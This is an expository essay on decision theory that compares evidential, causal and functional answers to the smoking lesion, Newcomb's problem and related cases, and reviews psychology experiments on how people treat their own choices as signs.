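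This argument shows that the people who produced the correlation can't all have had the same information, desires and way of deciding. It doesn't prove that smoking is right. Anyone who still wants to use the smoking case has to say how those people differed, and the advice about whether to smoke depends on that difference.

Suppose that one person in a hundred smokes by accident, whether or not they have the lesion. Half of these smokers have the lesion, the same proportion as among non-smokers. The risk is therefore 45.5% for both acts, and an evidentialist who knows this will smoke. Even if people with the lesion smoke by accident more often, deciding to smoke is still not evidence of the lesion, because the lesion affects only what happens after the decision.

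*Smoking Lesion Steelman* proposes a case with robots. Smoking is worth 10 to the half that like it and −1 to the other half. A hunter has a list of the robots that like smoking and destroys all of them, whether or not they smoke. Being destroyed is worth −100. The robots act on their desires but can't observe them, so they have no craving to notice. Each robot also smokes by accident on rare occasions.

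The evidential robots that like smoking can't all abstain, because smoking would no longer be a sign of anything and they would start again. If they all smoked, smoking would be an almost certain sign of destruction, so they would stop. They end up smoking just often enough for the worry to cancel out the pleasure. If the other robots smoke by accident 1% of the time, those that like it smoke about 1.5% of the time. About 60% of smokers are then on the list, compared with 50% of non-smokers, and this ten-point gap is worth 10, the same as the pleasure of smoking.

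Robots that follow causal decision theory and like smoking would all smoke. The hunter would destroy the same robots, but each would have had 10 more. This comparison is fairer than the averages in the original case because every robot that likes smoking has the same opportunities under either theory.

The essay concedes that a robot ignorant of its own desires is badly designed, and a comment on it uses that design to argue against causal theory. Suppose that for a robot that likes smoking, smoking is worth 10 if the hunter destroys the robot and −90 if the robot survives, while abstaining is worth 0. A causal robot that thinks it has an even chance of being on the list values smoking at −40 and abstains. But only robots on the list would want to smoke, so it would have gained 10 by smoking. Another contributor defended the causal advice because the robot doesn't know what it likes. The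 example at least suggests that some of the trouble comes from the robots' ignorance and would affect any theory.

The lesion could also affect which decision rule people follow. According to Neal, the philosopher Arif Ahmed considered this absurd. A realistic lesion would also increase smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation, and for them the evidential and causal rules give the same advice.

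Neal answers Ahmed with a story in which everyone has heard of the correlation. People once believed, wrongly, that smoking was a harmless sign of cancer. They all wanted to smoke, but only some did. Researchers later discovered that the smokers did get more cancer. A randomized trial showed that smoking wasn't the cause, and interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that something influences both cancer and the way people decide. Neal also rejects Eells's view that a rational agent can ignore this possibility, since even people who are trying to be rational make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades.

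In this version, the correlation holds among informed people who all want to smoke, and they have no craving to notice, so the evidential formula favours abstaining. Neal would still smoke. He argues that if you saw more cancer among people who seemed rational to you than among people who seemed irrational, you wouldn't try to protect yourself by acting irrationally. This comparison will persuade anyone who already thinks abstaining is irrational, but an evidentialist would describe the same observations as showing that sensible people tend to stay well.

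In this version, people also must not know in advance which rule they will follow. Suppose 95% of people with the lesion use the causal rule and 95% of those without it use the evidential one. A woman who knows she uses the evidential rule can already be 95% sure she lacks the lesion. She will therefore smoke, like someone who has checked and found no craving. If all evidentialists knew which rule they used, they would all smoke, and the correlation would disappear. Like Joe, they would no longer resemble the people the data came from.

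### Questions to ask about a real correlation

Suppose a nurse in 1995 reads that women who take vitamin E live longer. She should first ask how those women came to take it. If researchers assigned it at random, she can apply the results to herself, as long as she is similar to the people in the trial. If the women chose it themselves, she should ask what they knew or felt that influenced the choice, and whether she already knows the same about herself. If she knows that she smokes and rarely exercises, her taking a vitamin that careful people take is much weaker evidence that she will live longer.

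She should also ask when the researchers collected the data. Women who took vitamin E before the publicity had other reasons, but she would be taking it because of the publicity. The most useful figures would come from people who started for the same reason she would. Even these would include many careful people, so she would need to know whether the link remained among women with habits like hers. If it did, and she had no other explanation for it, a causalist would still want to know whether the vitamin was responsible, while an evidentialist would count the link as a reason to take the vitamin even if the vitamin did nothing.

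## Predictors and duplicates compared with lesions

Many people would smoke in the lesion case but take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, something you can't affect has already settled whether you get a large good. You then choose whether to take a small, sure gain, and taking it is evidence that you won't get the large good. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), following Gibbard and Harper, turns one problem into the other by renaming the entries in a table of probabilities. "Disposed to take both boxes" becomes "has the lesion", an empty box becomes death from cancer, and every number stays the same. Anyone who would smoke but take only one box needs to point to a difference between the cases that the table leaves out.

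### How little correlation Newcomb's problem needs

One possible difference between Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion is the stakes. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential formula favours taking one box when the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 50.1%, taking one box has an expected value of $501,000, and taking both has an expected value of $500,000. In the lesion case, smoking has to match the lesion more than 55.6% of the time before the formula favours abstaining. The threshold is higher because the pleasure of smoking is worth about a tenth as much as avoiding cancer, while the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the million.

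An evidentialist can therefore smoke and take one box if both correlations are weak. At 52%, taking one box is worth $520,000 and taking both is worth $481,000, while smoking is worth 112.7 and abstaining is worth 106.3. But this doesn't justify making both choices when the correlations are strong, or when the two problems have the same stakes, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the lesion case, where smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping death from cancer is worth $1,000,000.

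How people tell the story may matter too. In *Newcomb's Problem*, edited by Arif Ahmed, Gallow describes a version in which you already own a sealed cheque and must decide whether to give its writer £1,000. She made it out for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would pay, and for £1,000 if she predicted that you wouldn't. She is right 60% of the time, so the evidential formula gives paying a value of £599,400 and refusing a value of £400,600. Yet paying for a cheque you already have seems much more like giving up a harmless pleasure for nothing.

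### Three ways to predict a choice

The table of probabilities also leaves out how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor only tests your DNA for a gene that half the population has. Among people with the gene, 90% take both boxes, and among people without it, 90% take one. The predictor leaves the closed box empty for everyone with the gene. This is the lesion case with money instead of cancer. The gene causes the correlation through whatever tastes or habits of thought it produces. If it gives people a liking for sure gains and you can tell whether you have that liking, your choice is no further evidence about what is in the box. The correlation also disappears if you decide because of a new argument that is equally persuasive to people with and without the gene.

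A predictor might instead study your personality. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher’s paradox*, imagine a game show where an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants before they play. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* gives a more ordinary example: you are deciding whether to study for an exam, and a teacher who knows you well has already written down your mark. Your choice is correlated with the prediction because the predictor relies on your lasting beliefs, desires and habits, and you use the same ones to decide. Knowing your own character would screen off your choice from the prediction only if you knew it about as well as the predictor does.

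Changing your mind on the day may not help either, because the interview may have shown that you would. Viger and colleagues describe a contestant who convinces herself that she will take one box, concludes at the last moment that the million must be there, and takes both boxes. They think Cassandra would usually predict this.

With Newcomb's stakes, Cassandra would not need to foresee many changes of mind. Suppose you notice that you are inclined to take both boxes, and that she is right 90% of the time about people who follow their inclination. She foresees a fraction f of changes of mind, and is right 90% of the time about the final choices of those people. For everyone else, she goes by the inclination. If you switch to one box, your chance of the million is 0.1 + 0.8f. The evidential formula favours switching if this is above 0.101, which means she has to foresee just over one change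 of mind in 800.

Finally, a predictor might run a copy of your reasoning on the information you will have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one gives 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, you know the other will too, though neither affects the other. The correlation exists because the same procedure gives the same result from the same inputs. Even if you know your inclinations, your choice is still evidence about the copy's choice, because any second thought that leads you to abandon an inclination leads the copy to abandon it too. Your choice could differ from the copy's only because of something the copy lacks, such as a remark you overheard after the predictor made the copy.

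A copy may even give causalists a reason to take one box. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay critical of Yudkowsky and Soares, reports the argument that you can't be sure you aren't the copy. If you are, choosing one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If the copy cares about the real person's winnings, a causalist should take one box when the probability of being the copy is above about 0.1%. This argument applies only to predictions that involve someone with experiences like yours, so it doesn't cover predictions based on a DNA test or an interview.

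### A duplicate facing the same choice

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case with a duplicate instead of a predictor. You and your exact psychological duplicate sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If you both cooperate, you each get $1,000,000, and if you both defect, you each get $1,000. If only one of you defects, that person gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

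Your possible winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with cooperating in place of taking one box. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are equivalent. Defecting earns you $1,000 more than cooperating whatever your duplicate does, so causal decision theory recommends it. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating, because if you cooperate, your duplicate almost certainly will too.

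As with the copy, your duplicate's choice is correlated with yours because you both go through the same reasoning, so a new thought that changes your mind will probably occur to your duplicate too. A distraction in only one of the rooms could lead you to choose differently. But the argument that you might be the copy no longer works if each of you cares only about your own money, because whichever one you are, cooperating costs you $1,000 and benefits the other.

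The other player doesn't have to be an exact duplicate for an evidentialist to cooperate. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, points out that real people often treat their own choices as a sign of what others will do. With these payoffs, a 50.05% chance that the other person will choose as you do is enough to favor cooperating.

### Why one rule might cover every case

Ahmed asks of lesions, predictors and duplicates alike whether your choice is still evidence about the outcome given everything you know. In Ahmed's view, a realistic lesion would affect your choice only through desires and beliefs you already know about, so you can smoke. Ahmed would take one box in Newcomb's problem because, as Gallow reports, people who choose that way tend to end up with more money. Ahmed can therefore accept the popular pair of choices without treating lesions and predictors as fundamentally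 different. But this relies on a form of the tickle defence. If smoking were still evidence of the lesion given everything you know about yourself, the same rule would tell you to abstain.

Causalists can treat the cases alike for a simpler reason, which is that you can't influence the lesion, the money or the duplicate's choice, however your choice is correlated with them. Gallow points out that predictability affects the evidentialist's advice but not the causalist's. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, causalists often argue that because it is clearly irrational to give up smoking when that can't remove a lesion, it is also irrational to leave $1,000 behind when that can't fill a box.

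Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a causalist would treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion differently if she could bind herself in advance. She would sign a contract to take one box if it took effect before the prediction, because signing would make the predictor more likely to put in the million. She would refuse a contract not to smoke, because it would do nothing for her health. But this difference depends on what the predictor looks at. If it looked only at her DNA, it would ignore the contract, and she would have no reason to sign. Some causalists also accept that she should sign before the prediction if she can, but take both boxes if she didn't sign.

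Two variations from online discussions show that the label "lesion" or "predictor" doesn't determine which kind of problem a case is. In a comment on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a malevolent being examines an embryo, predicts whether the person will grow up to smoke, and gives future smokers a lesion whose only effect is cancer. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, because the lesion is a response to a predicted choice and doesn't influence that choice. In a comment on *The Smoking Lesion*, someone decides whether to put the million in the box and uses a device that subtly influences your brain, so that you take one box if the money is there and both if it isn't, though you feel that you are deciding normally. The device plays the same role as the lesion in the original smoking case, and the commenter thinks that anyone who takes one box here should also refuse to smoke.

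### A gene that makes smoking harmful

In *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, Armstrong challenges causal decision theory with a different smoking case, adapted from Andy Egan. A rare gene both makes people smoke and makes smoking dangerous for them. In the example's population of 100,000, 1,000 people have the gene and 950 of them smoke, compared with 99 of the other 99,000. The risk of cancer is 90% for smokers with the gene and 1% for everyone else. About 91% of smokers have the gene, so 81.6% of smokers get cancer.

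| | Risk if you smoke | Risk if you abstain | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential formula | 81.6% | 1% | 78.4 | 149 |
| Causal formula | 1.9% | 1% | 158.1 | 149 |

The causal formula keeps your probability of having the gene at 1%, so it recommends smoking, even though nine in ten smokers are seriously harming themselves. If more than about 11% of people had the gene, the causal formula would recommend abstaining too. The dominance argument for smoking doesn't apply here, because people with the gene do much better if they abstain.

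Causalists could require you to update on your own leanings before you act, as Joyce does in response to Egan's case of shooting a tyrant. As you become more inclined to smoke, you become more confident that you have the gene, and smoking looks worse. If you can update freely, deliberation stops when you are about 12% sure that you will smoke. At that point the two acts are equally good, whereas the evidential formula clearly favours abstaining. This reply makes the causal advice less reckless, but the advice still doesn't match the common judgement that you shouldn't smoke.

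A commenter on Armstrong's post also replies with a quantity from epidemiology, the effect of treatment on the treated. It compares the cancer rate among people who naturally smoke with the rate they would have had if they had abstained. Here that effect is 80.6 percentage points, while the average effect across the whole population is 0.9. If you know you are a natural smoker, the effect on the treated is the causal comparison that applies to you.

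The same quantity is zero in the original lesion case, because 85.55% of the smokers would have got cancer even if they had abstained. In Newcomb's problem, taking the second box makes those who take it $1,000 richer. A causalist who uses this measure can therefore avoid smoking in Armstrong's case but smoke in the original one, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Functional decision theory

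Functional decision theory gives a principled reason for smoking and taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a procedure that turns beliefs and goals into an act. To evaluate an option, you suppose that your procedure selects it and ask what else would then be different. In the notation for interventions, the theory differs from causal decision theory as follows:

Causal: expected utility given do(act = a)

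Functional: expected utility given do(output of your procedure = a)

If a predictor works out what your procedure will select, supposing that the procedure selects both boxes means supposing that the closed box is probably empty. Each option then has the same value as under the evidential formula, so the theory recommends taking one box. A lesion involves no prediction of your procedure, so the risk of cancer is the same whatever the procedure selects, as under the causal formula, and the theory recommends smoking. It also recommends cooperating with a duplicate.

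The presence of a predictor isn't enough to make a correlation a reason to act. Suppose your house may have termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does sends you a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is free of termites and you will pay, or if it has termites and you won't. Once you have the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites, even if you know yourself perfectly, so an evidentialist pays. But your decision procedure affects whether you get the letter, not whether you have termites. If one house in ten has termites, people who would pay lose $100,900 on average, while people who would refuse lose $100,000. Both functional and causal decision theory recommend refusing.

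The theory's main technical problem is that your procedure can select only one option from a given starting point. Supposing that it selects another is like supposing that 6,288 plus 1,048 isn't 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of what follows from such impossible suppositions. They respond that mathematicians reason successfully about unproved statements that may turn out to be contradictory, and that people can often tell what someone predicting them would do. But the theory also needs a diagram of what depends on your procedure, and they have no general method for drawing one. The essay that reports the argument about copies concludes that functional decision theory is too underspecified to give real recommendations.

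MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the theory doesn't recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although that recommendation is a large part of its appeal. For example, the theory doesn't recommend it when the predictor tests your DNA, or predicts from your nationality because Scots usually take one box and English people usually take both. A supporter can accept this and say that you should take one box only if the prediction depends on how you reason.

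MacAskill also objects that small physical changes can reverse the theory's advice. If a predictor started with a few signs of your character and gradually added detail until it had a full model of your reasoning, the advice would switch somewhere along the way from taking both boxes to taking one. Yet there may be no exact point at which the predictor begins to run your procedure. A small physical change can also reverse the advice of causal decision theory if it creates or removes a causal link. But causalists can at least appeal to a notion of causal influence that everyone uses outside decision theory.

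MacAskill's most direct objection to functional decision theory is that it sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 when you see both boxes full. If you see the million, functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000, while evidential and causal decision theory recommend taking it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who would take it hardly ever see the million. That is a good reason to want to be someone who would leave the $1,000, but it is harder to see why it should persuade someone who already sees both sums and wants as much money as possible. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, defend the theory with further cases, including one where they consider the best act causally dominated.

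### An early decision as the common cause

Spohn once defended taking both boxes, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that a causalist should take one. He separates the decision from the act. If you decide before the prediction, your decision can cause both the act and the prediction. Deciding to take one box then has good effects in the ordinary causal sense, and you later carry out that decision.

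Spohn models this on a puzzle about a toxin. A scientist will give you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will check your intention, and you get the reward whether or not you drink. If you put off deciding until tomorrow, you have no reason to drink. But if you can decide tonight to drink, with no intention of reconsidering, your decision causes both the reward and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

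Spohn applies the same distinction to smoking. If a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer, you should smoke, since abstaining doesn't affect the gene. If the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would avoid having the desire and so wouldn't smoke. Spohn thinks a lesion is like the gene, while the decision in Newcomb's problem is like the harmful desire.

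People in Newcomb's problem usually hear about the boxes after the prediction, which is a difficulty for Spohn's account. Spohn suggests that you may have been committed to taking one box all along simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment. You can likewise believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account.

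Viger and colleagues try to strengthen it by treating a decision as a long process, like a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left, but a player who plans to omit it will hit the ball badly. They agree that if a contestant falls ill and a friend whom Cassandra never interviewed takes her place, the friend should take both boxes. A causalist can answer that the contestant herself is in much the same position by the time she chooses. The earlier part of the process may have influenced Cassandra, but the contestant can no longer change it. If she can still take the second box, taking it will make her $1,000 richer.

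### Counting the choice as a cause

Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, defend taking one box by questioning what causalists mean by a cause. In an example they take from the philosopher Michael Dummett, a man finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, the envelope doesn't contain a bill. He can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to keep saying it, even though someone had sealed the envelope the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of two pence for each "Click!", which turns the example into a Newcomb problem.

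Price and Liu then ask causalists how they know that the word doesn't affect the envelope's contents. If causalists answer that causes can't come after their effects, they must explain why a rule about time should determine what it is rational to do. If they instead define a cause as something it would be rational to use to get a result, they can't know whether the word is a cause until they have settled whether it is rational to say it. Price and Liu favour the second approach, which Price also took in 2011. Since people who take one box get rich, Price and Liu count the choice as a cause of the prediction, so the causal formula also recommends taking one box.

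Price and Liu treat smoking differently from the cases with predictors and duplicates because they expect people who give it up to lower their chance of cancer to gain nothing. Someone who would have smoked but abstains for this reason is as likely to have the gene as any smoker, and also misses the pleasure of smoking. Price and Liu conclude, without assuming anything about causes, that abstaining doesn't cause good health.

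Gallow objects that Price and Liu's case isn't a Newcomb problem by Joyce's definition, which rules out backward causation. On that definition, they have changed the problem instead of showing that a causalist should take one box in the original. Price and Liu would reply that causalists can't rule out backward causation by stipulation when the two sides disagree about what "cause" means.

Price and Liu's treatment of smoking also depends on what happens to people who change their minds. If the lesion influenced even the decision to abstain for health reasons, people who abstained for those reasons would get less cancer than smokers. By their own test, Price and Liu would then have to say that declining a cigarette today can prevent a lesion that would have been present since birth.

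## Experiments on how people treat their own choices

Pearl thinks a person deciding whether to smoke should treat her choice as an intervention, set independently of its usual causes. In psychologists' experiments, people mostly reason this way when someone explains the causes to them, but they will also put up with pain to produce a sign of good health.

### When people know the causes

In *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, Sloman and Hagmayer (2006) proposed that people decide by imagining interventions in a simplified causal model. If so, people's choices should depend on why a correlation exists as well as how strong it is.

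In an early test, Sloman and Hagmayer told some participants that one event directly caused another, and told others that a hidden common cause explained the correlation between the two events. Participants wanted to bring about the first event when they were told it caused the second, and were comparatively indifferent when they were told it didn't. Nichols and Danks (2007) describe the test in *Decision Making Using Learned Causal Structures*.

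*Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (Hagmayer and Sloman, 2009) reports four experiments. In the first two, participants chose according to the causal structure of the situation rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants treated choices and interventions similarly.

These results count against the idea that people simply pick whatever act goes with the best outcomes. They don't show that people are causalists, because an evidentialist who believes that her choice is an intervention gives the same answers:

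| | Smoking causes cancer | A lesion causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Causal formula | Abstain | Smoke |
| Evidential formula, choice is an intervention | Abstain | Smoke |
| Evidential formula, lesion influences the choice | Abstain | Abstain |

Participants behaved like someone in one of the first two rows. To tell which one, researchers would need participants who accept that the lesion influences their choice, and that their choice is still evidence about the lesion given everything else they know about themselves. In the last two experiments, people may have treated their choices like interventions because they assumed that nothing was influencing those choices in such a way.

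Nichols and Danks tested whether people also choose well when they have to work out the causes for themselves. They showed 48 students a series of plants, each treated with one of two fertilizers, both or neither. The students then picked a fertilizer and earned $1 if their plant bloomed. When only one fertilizer worked, 45 of the 48 chose it (94%). When both worked but one was stronger, 39 chose the stronger one (81%). The students' judgments about what caused blooming were less accurate than their choices. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated the useless fertilizer −23 on average, as if it prevented blooming.

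But the two fertilizers were uncorrelated, and no common cause linked either to blooming. In the first condition, 75% of plants that received the working fertilizer bloomed, compared with 37.5% of those that received the useless one. A student who only compared those rates would have chosen correctly without thinking about causes.

Causal information may also be less useful in everyday decisions than in invented ones. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, gave 337 Americans four questions about health and personal finance, each with a causal diagram, a text with the same content, or no extra information. People chose the right answer 61.6% of the time with no extra information, 53.5% with the text and 50.1% with the diagram. Many drew on their own experience and preferences, or on guesses about what would be easy to do. The questions didn't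 ask people to distinguish a cause of an outcome from a mere sign of it, but the results suggest caution about assuming that people who reason well about a stranger's invented problem will reason as well about their own choices.

### The cold-water experiment

In the best-known experiment on choosing actions that are signs of a good outcome, Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear it. The researchers then told them that people have one of two types of heart, and that the effect of exercise on a person's tolerance of cold reveals which type they have. They told some students that people with the healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, and told the others that people with the healthier type tolerate it worse. The students also saw charts of how long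 people with each type live, according to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010) in *Self-deception as self-signalling*. The students then spent a minute on an exercise bike and put their arm back in the water.

Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they believed was healthier. According to the Stanford University News Service, most also denied consciously trying to change it, and the few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis. Tversky called this denial an essential step in concluding that you are healthy.

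Evidential decision theory doesn't recommend what these students did, even though they put effort into producing a sign of something they couldn't change. Suppose a student lasts 40 seconds before exercise and 50 seconds afterwards, and knows that she would have given up at 40 again if she hadn't forced herself to go on. Her extra ten seconds are no evidence about her heart, just as a barometer needle that you push down is no evidence about the weather. The heart was supposed to affect how much cold she could bear, not whether she would decide to cheat. An evidentialist who knew she was forcing herself to go on would therefore have no reason to do it.

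The philosopher Kent Bach described a similar mistake after researchers reported that balding men had more heart disease. The proposed explanation was that male hormones contribute to both conditions. Some men who had never minded being bald might still respond to the report by using a hair-growth treatment. Such a man knows that the treatment made his hair grow back, so the regrowth is no evidence about his heart.

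The students who admitted trying seem to have understood that a result you produce on purpose isn't a sign of its usual cause, since they trusted the diagnosis less. Those who denied trying may have understood this too, if they needed to deny their effort to believe the good news. Both groups would then have accepted the principle that people appeared to follow in Hagmayer and Sloman's experiments, but differed about whether they had produced the result on purpose.

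### Did they know they were trying?

Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the students who denied trying to change their tolerance believed their own denial, but at some level also believed that they had tried. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, objects that the second belief isn't needed to explain what happened. The students wanted to have healthy hearts and believed that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one. This desire and belief could have led them to hold on longer, or give up sooner, without any awareness of what they were doing. Mele compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, but sincerely thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer.

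Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that wishful thinking usually distorts how people interpret evidence they already have, whereas these students had to create the evidence. To do that, they argue, something in the students had to register the difference between the tolerance they would have shown anyway and the tolerance they were aiming for. That seems right, but registering the difference need not involve a belief, just as a person can adjust her balance on a boat without an opinion about how far she was leaning.

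On either account, the students were wrong about their own motives. This is a problem for the tickle defence, which relies on people knowing their desires well enough that their choices give them no further evidence. The experiment is also a poor test of which decision theory people accept, because someone who doesn't realise she is choosing can't be applying a rule about how to choose.

### Room for doubt

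If self-deception works by hiding an intervention, it should be harder when the intervention is easy to see. *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, 2010) tested this in four experiments. People were told to track dots as quickly as they could, after learning that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. Anyone who followed the instruction would have gone equally fast in either case. The researchers found self-deception when feedback about performance was vague, but not when it used precise values.

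The proposed explanation is that vague feedback lets people choose how to see their own behaviour. They can then intervene but treat the result as something they only observed. In *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception*, von Hippel, Shakarchi and Lakin similarly found that people with a self-serving view of which tasks mattered also cheated on mathematics problems, but only when they could excuse the cheating as unintentional.

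*Effort denial in self-deception* develops this into a theory of mixed beliefs. People think an action may have come from a free choice or from factors outside their conscious control, and they shift their confidence toward whichever explanation suits them. In one experiment, women changed their tolerance of pain when it supposedly revealed how good their skin would be in future, but they rated their effort as if they had done the opposite. The same pattern appeared with a hidden-picture task that supposedly measured self-control.

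Stern also argued that people can be partly confident that they are intervening, but that this confidence should follow the evidence. In the lesion example, someone could make herself feel safer by adjusting this confidence to suit herself. Suppose a woman has refused a cigarette. If she is 90% confident that something unconnected with the lesion settled her choice, she should put her risk of cancer at 41.5%. If she persuades herself that the chance was only 50%, her estimate falls by 16 percentage points to 25.5%, even though she has learned nothing about her body.

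### When the good news is itself a benefit

People may also value reassurance for its own sake. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec build this into a model of self-signalling, in which people learn about their own hidden characteristics from what they do. Let θ be the characteristic, θ° its actual value, and x the option a person chooses. The total value of the option is:

V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) × p(θ | x)

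The ordinary utility of the option is u, v(θ) is how good or bad it would feel to discover that the characteristic is θ, and λ is the weight of such feelings. In the cold-water experiment, u covers the pain of staying in the water, and the sum covers the relief or anxiety that follows.

The sum uses probabilities conditional on the act, as the evidential formula does, but it measures how the person will feel about the news rather than how well things are likely to go. That difference matters to a causalist, who can count peace of mind as an effect of abstaining but not better health.

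Suppose that a causalist would get relief worth r from being sure she has no lesion, that partial confidence brings a proportional share of it, and that λ is 1. Abstaining makes her 95% confident that she has no lesion, so it brings relief worth 0.95r. Smoking makes her only 5% confident, so it brings relief worth 0.05r, plus the usual pleasure of 10. If r is greater than about 11.1, she should abstain for the sake of the relief. This works only if abstaining reassures her. If she regards her choice as an intervention, she stays 50% confident either way and should smoke.

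In their own experiment, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec paid people to perform a categorisation task and asked them repeatedly to judge how well they were doing. These judgements couldn't improve their performance, but could make them feel more likely to win. The amount of self-deception varied with the financial incentives. People who deceived themselves moderately were the most confident, which fits the idea that more blatant self-deception is harder to believe.

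Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also report an unpublished study by Dhar and Wertenbroch, in which shoppers would pay relatively more for a healthy food such as apples when the alternatives included treats such as cookies. Choosing the apples was then evidence of self-control, which it couldn't be when everything on offer was healthy.

### Voting and cooperating

People's stated intentions, like their actions, can follow good signs rather than causal reasoning. In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, students who voted could imagine that they were inducing like-minded people to vote too. Under the other, a student's vote was no sign of the result. A single vote had the same causal impact under both theories, but students who heard the first were more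 likely to say they would vote.

Voting is closer to the lesion case than the cold-water experiment is, because a deliberate vote can still be evidence. If people who resemble you are weighing the same considerations, your decision to vote is evidence that they will vote, even if you know exactly why you made it. Quattrone and Tversky call the effect the voter's illusion. The name fits someone who thinks that her vote makes others turn out, but an evidentialist doesn't need to think that. If victory matters 100 times as much to her as the effort of voting, she should vote whenever voting raises her estimate of her side's chances by more than one percentage point.

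Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, explain similar behaviour differently. In a prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated more often when they didn't know what the other player had done than when they knew. Shafir and Tversky attribute this to people failing to think through each possibility separately, and interpret one-boxing in Newcomb's problem the same way. They also discuss "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something already settled, without really believing they can.

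People seem to violate the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an option knowing that an event had happened, and would also prefer it knowing that the event hadn't, you should prefer it when you don't know. *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests that people may have one good reason to choose the option if the event happened and a different one if it didn't, so neither reason seems clearly to apply while they are uncertain.

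In Newcomb's problem, though, this principle leads to the dominance argument for taking both boxes, which evidentialists reject. Evidentialists would also predict the pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating may be evidence that the other player cooperated, but only until you learn what they did. After that, defecting gets you a better outcome. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by asking players to consider both of the other player's possible choices before making their own. Someone who had merely failed to consider them might switch to defecting, but a convinced evidentialist would still cooperate.

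### From what people do to what they should do

It is hard to tell from the behaviour of the students in the cold-water experiment alone whether they were rational. Tversky and the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy discussed them at the same Stanford colloquium and drew different conclusions. Tversky considered it irrational to try to influence the test, since a good result can't make anyone healthier. Dupuy thought there were two forms of rationality, one that aims to produce future benefits and one that aims to provide evidence today of one's salvation. He thought the second might be equally valid when people can't know the causes of what will happen to them.

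Dupuy's historical example was the Calvinists, who believed that God had chosen who would be saved before they did anything to deserve it. They did good works as a sign that they were among the chosen. Quattrone and Tversky had argued in 1985 that a Calvinist might have a stronger motive to behave well than a Catholic, because a single sin would be enough evidence of the Calvinist's damnation, while a Catholic could make up for a sin.

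A survey of Calvinists could establish how many of them reasoned this way and how much good it led them to do. An evidentialist would approve if good works were still a sign of salvation when people did them in order to have the sign. A causalist would approve only of what the works achieved, including any comfort they gave, regardless of how many Calvinists disagreed.
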